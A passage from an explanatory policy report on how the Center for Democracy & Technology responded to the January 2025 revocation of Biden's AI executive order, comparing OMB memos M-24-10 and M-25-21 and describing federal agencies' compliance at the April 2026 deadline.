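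The minimum practices were not due until December 1, a month after the White House declared success. The agencies had appointed officials and written plans, but most did not yet have to show that the AI systems they used were accurate or fair. Only 21 of the 42 plans that Wang and colleagues examined described steps to make sure that inventory entries were complete, which was one of CDT's main concerns.

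Agencies listed over 1,700 uses of AI in their 2024 inventories, more than twice as many as in 2023. Part of the increase probably came from new uses of AI and part from better reporting, but the totals do not separate the two.

Congress had not passed the comprehensive privacy law that CDT wanted. Members introduced more than 120 AI bills in 2024, according to Andrews, but few got out of committee. M-24-10 could help someone whose claim a federal agency had rejected with the help of AI, but not someone whom a private landlord had turned down using screening software.

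## What CDT said when the order was revoked, and what survived

Trump revoked the 2023 order on January 20, 2025, within hours of taking office. The revocation is one line in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and other actions on subjects from COVID-19 to offshore drilling. In its opening section, Trump attacked diversity programs, border policy and "climate extremism" but did not mention AI. He also revoked a 2023 order on racial equity, from which Young had taken the definition of algorithmic discrimination in M-24-10.

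On January 23 Trump signed a second order, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which dealt only with AI. He told three advisers to review everything agencies had done under the 2023 order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind any action that hindered American "global AI dominance", but they could keep the rest. OMB had 60 days to revise M-24-10 and M-24-18, its memos on using and buying AI.

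In the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), the White House argued that the 2023 order placed "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on companies and would stifle innovation, but it gave no example and no estimate of the cost. Outsiders could not judge the burden on AI developers because the developers' reports to the government were confidential. According to an Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety*, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the AI company Scale and an admirer of the new administration, called the order too long but strongly agreed with some of it, and he declined to name a harmful part.

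### Givens's response

Givens defended agencies' work under the order but did not condemn the revocation. In a statement to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, she argued that the work had matched bipartisan interest in Congress and was "largely in line with the priorities President Trump laid out" in his first term. She added that adopting AI responsibly was in everyone's interest "with or without the Order in effect". She told the Associated Press that the reports and recommendations were finished and "available for everyone to build on".

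She had good grounds for the comparison with Trump's first term, at least on the government's own use of AI. In its January 23 fact sheet, the White House credited Trump with issuing the "first-ever guidance for Federal agency adoption of AI" in 2020, partly to foster public trust. Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution also told IAPP that the broad strokes of Biden's order resembled Trump's earlier ones. The comparison does not extend to the reports Biden's order required from developers, because Trump's first-term orders had no such requirement.

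Givens went further in another remark to the Associated Press: "The executive order's work is completed, whether or not it's rescinded." When CDT reprinted the quotation in its January 24 newsletter, *CDT Stands Against Gutting of Independent Government Surveillance Watchdog* (2025), it narrowed the opening to "[Those parts of] the executive order's work [are] completed". CDT may have been restoring her meaning rather than retreating from it, since the Associated Press used the remark in a passage about agencies' studies. But a reader who saw only the original sentence would have thought that the revocation changed almost nothing.

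CDT gave the revocation little space in the newsletter, listing it under press coverage. The lead story was Trump's threat to fire the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which monitors government surveillance. Without them, the board could not open investigations. Givens called the threat an "effort to shoot the watchdog" and urged the Senate to act. The newsletter did not mention Executive Order 14179, which Trump had signed the day before.

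Two of CDT's allies reacted to the revocation much more angrily. In *CAP's Alondra Nelson Condemns Dangerous Repeal of AI Executive Order*, Nelson, of the Center for American Progress, called it "payback to Silicon Valley billionaires" and said it would leave the public unprotected from AI's harms. She had helped design Biden's approach to AI as acting director of the White House science office. On January 31, EPIC (2025) called removing the safeguards "irresponsible" and said there was no evidence that basic transparency and reporting had slowed the spread of AI.

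Nelson and EPIC both overstated the immediate effect of the revocation. Civil rights law and M-24-10 still applied that day, and, contrary to EPIC's claim, Trump had not told agencies to undo everything they had done to comply with the order. But both pointed out that companies no longer had to tell the government about their safety tests, a real loss that Givens's published comments do not mention.

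CDT did not explain its milder tone, but one likely reason is tactical. Trump's officials were about to decide which parts of the work to keep, and Givens gave them a reason to keep it by describing it as bipartisan and close to Trump's own policy. She may also have cared less about the reports from developers than about guidance and government use, the parts of the order she had emphasized in 2023. She probably wasn't afraid to criticize Trump, given what she said about the oversight board that same week.

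### How much of the work was complete

Givens was mostly right about the reports. Shaundra Watson of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told IAPP that finished reports and recommendations would probably stay in place unless agencies replaced them. But the Labor Department's guidance on avoiding discrimination when hiring with AI later disappeared from government websites, according to *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026). Employers who kept a copy can still follow its advice, but they can no longer rely on it as the department's current position.

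Her claim fits the order's continuing duties much less well. Developers' duty to report to the government had no natural end date, and it lapsed on January 20. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation in September 2024 that would have made such reports routine, but had not finalized it. IAPP reported that the revocation also halted rulemaking.

The safeguards for agencies' own AI were also far from complete when Trump revoked the order. M-24-10's minimum practices had been mandatory for only 50 days. The memo survived the revocation because OMB had also based it on two statutes, but three days later Trump ordered it revised. Agencies' use case inventories were more secure because they were based on the Advancing American AI Act. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) still cites that act, along with Trump's 2020 order.

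### The memos that replaced Biden's

OMB's new director issued two replacement memos on April 3, 2025, ten days late. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21; Vought, 2025) replaced M-24-10, and M-25-22 replaced the procurement memo. Another White House fact sheet, *Eliminating Barriers for Federal Artificial Intelligence Use and Procurement* (2025), said the new approach removed "burdensome agency reporting requirements". But M-25-21 kept much of the old structure, including chief AI officers, published compliance plans and annual inventories.

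| Subject | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | Rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI | One category, high-impact AI |
| Overturning the presumption that a listed use is covered | Only the chief AI officer could do it, after a risk assessment | An "appropriate agency official" can do it by notifying the chief AI officer in writing |
| Minimum practices | Nine for both categories, six more for rights-impacting AI | Seven for all high-impact AI |
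| Discrimination | Test for significant gaps between demographic groups and correct harmful ones | Assess possible effects on civil rights and plan how to reduce unlawful discrimination |
| People affected | Notice of an adverse decision, human review, and a human alternative where practicable | Human review and appeal "when appropriate" |
| Pilot programs | No general exemption for real-world use | Exempt if small, short and certified by the chief AI officer |
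| Waivers | Allowed if compliance would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations | Same grounds |
| Publication | Inventories, with summaries of waivers and overturned presumptions | Same |

The waiver rules changed less than some commentators said. The 2025 grounds for a waiver are almost identical in wording to Biden's, though Langevin described them as more permissive. M-24-10 had already required public disclosure of waivers, which Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) described as new. CDT had asked OMB in 2023 to tighten the grounds for waivers, but OMB did not, so this weakness survived along with the safeguards.

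The larger losses were in protections for individuals. Under M-25-21, an agency that uses AI to help decide disability claims must still test the software, assess its impact, monitor it and train its staff. But it no longer has a specific duty to check whether the software makes more mistakes for one racial group than another, or to tell a claimant that AI contributed to a rejection. A claimant who doesn't know that software was involved may appeal without questioning it.

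The single category has some advantages. For all high-impact AI, agencies must now offer appeals, when appropriate, and a way for the public to give feedback. M-24-10 required these only for rights-impacting uses. CDT's Quinn Anex-Ries told IAPP that one category would probably be "significantly easier" for agencies to apply because they would have only one decision to make.

CDT also kept some of what it had won from OMB. The presumed high-impact uses still include face recognition and vehicle tracking by law enforcement. Agencies must still weigh AI's expected benefits against an alternative, though they need only compare AI with their existing processes. This requirement now applies even when they can measure the benefits. But the new list omits the monitoring of public housing tenants, which OMB had added to the 2024 list after CDT raised it.

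Vought also gave agencies 365 days to put the seven practices in place but rescinded the old ones immediately. An agency could use high-impact software for another year without completing either set of safeguards, so the continuity the administration promised was weaker during that year than a comparison of the two memos suggests.

### How CDT judged the new memos

Anex-Ries described the memos to IAPP as "a refinement and iteration of what was already in place" and said agencies should not throw out their earlier work. He took the similarities as a sign of growing agreement on how the government should manage AI. The similarities also have a legal explanation, since Vought noted that the AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue such a memo. But the law did not dictate all seven practices, so the administration chose to keep some safeguards it could have dropped.

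Anex-Ries worried most about whether agencies would follow the memos. Reporters had alleged that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting team, was giving AI sensitive data and using it to help decide which federal employees should keep their jobs. Anex-Ries saw a "clear tension" between these uses and the memos' aims, and told MeriTalk that DOGE might not be complying with many of the core practices. M-25-21 presumes that AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for firing a federal employee. But agencies had until April 2026 to adopt the new practices, so the memo offered little immediate protection to anyone fired this way.

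Experts disagreed more sharply about M-25-22, the procurement memo. Brookings found the continuity between the old and new memos more striking than the changes, citing shared rules on competition and risk. It also noted that M-25-22 barred suppliers from training commercial models on nonpublic government data without an agency's explicit consent. Goodman (2025), in *Accelerating AI in the US Government*, concluded that the memo "all but erases" Biden's version and listed what was missing, including the requirement to follow NIST's risk framework, the contract terms for generative AI and the attention to equity.

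Givens had argued in 2023 that federal purchasing could change products throughout the market. Goodman thought the new administration had little interest in using its purchases that way. Anex-Ries still expected the government's rules to guide companies that wanted federal contracts. He had a point, because an agency often needs a supplier's help to test a high-impact system. But the supplier has less reason to find out how its product performs for different groups if the agency doesn't have to ask.

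On July 23, 2025, Trump signed an order against "woke AI", telling agencies to buy only language models that met his standard of ideological neutrality. CDT objected that the Supreme Court does not let the government use its spending to control contractors' speech outside the scope of a contract, according to Axios (2025). This objection is compatible with CDT's earlier support for contract standards, because an agency that asks for a product's error rates is checking what it buys, while one that tries to control what the company's model tells other customers is regulating speech. The objection still leaves the government free to specify much about the version it buys.

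### The April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to apply the seven practices to their high-impact AI or stop using it. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop reporters contacted 28 agencies and checked their public inventories. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and withdrawn or retired four others. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory listed the independent review as incomplete and the monitoring as still in development.

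Other agencies reduced their obligations by reclassifying AI tools as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this for two Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it for a records management system. These may have been sensible corrections, since office software often isn't used to make decisions about anyone's rights. But an agency could also avoid the safeguards for a riskier tool by reclassifying it, and M-25-21 had made that easier.

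The departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services neither posted updated inventories nor answered FedScoop. They may still have run the tests, since agencies may keep their test results and impact assessments private, but the public could not check. Homeland Security was using an app called Mobile Fortify, with which agents photograph people and match their faces against a database. OMB's rules covered this kind of technology in immigration enforcement, as CDT and its allies had wanted, but someone whom an agent misidentified had no updated inventory in which to check whether the department had followed the rules.

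Anex-Ries told FedScoop it was "pretty concerning" that some agencies were still struggling to report progress, because they had been working on similar practices since March 2024. Few agencies had used waivers, but he expected more to appear. FedScoop found one waiver at the Department of Energy, whose chief AI officer had waived the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos.

On April 22 the Center for Democracy & Technology (2026) summed up its review of the memo's first year as "progress on paper, but gaps in practice". It blamed shrinking resources, unclear requirements and ideological pressure. There is good evidence that resources shrank. Langevin notes that 317,000 people left the federal workforce in 2025 and that the government cut specialist teams, including Homeland Security's AI Corps. Meanwhile, the number of agencies reporting uses of AI rose from 21 in 2023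 to 41 in 2025, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*. The government therefore had fewer people to check AI while more agencies reported using it.

Privacy, one of CDT's oldest concerns, remained a weak point in OMB's guidance. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) asked a panel of experts what made it hard to protect privacy when using AI, then compared ten of the challenges they named with the guidance. GAO's *OMB Action Needed to Address Privacy-Related Gaps in Federal Guidance* (2026) reports that the guidance fully addressed only two: the need for a skilled workforce and the ability to expand AI systems with privacy protections. GAO left out three other challenges because OMB could not reasonably address them, noting that OMB has no authority to change privacy statutes.
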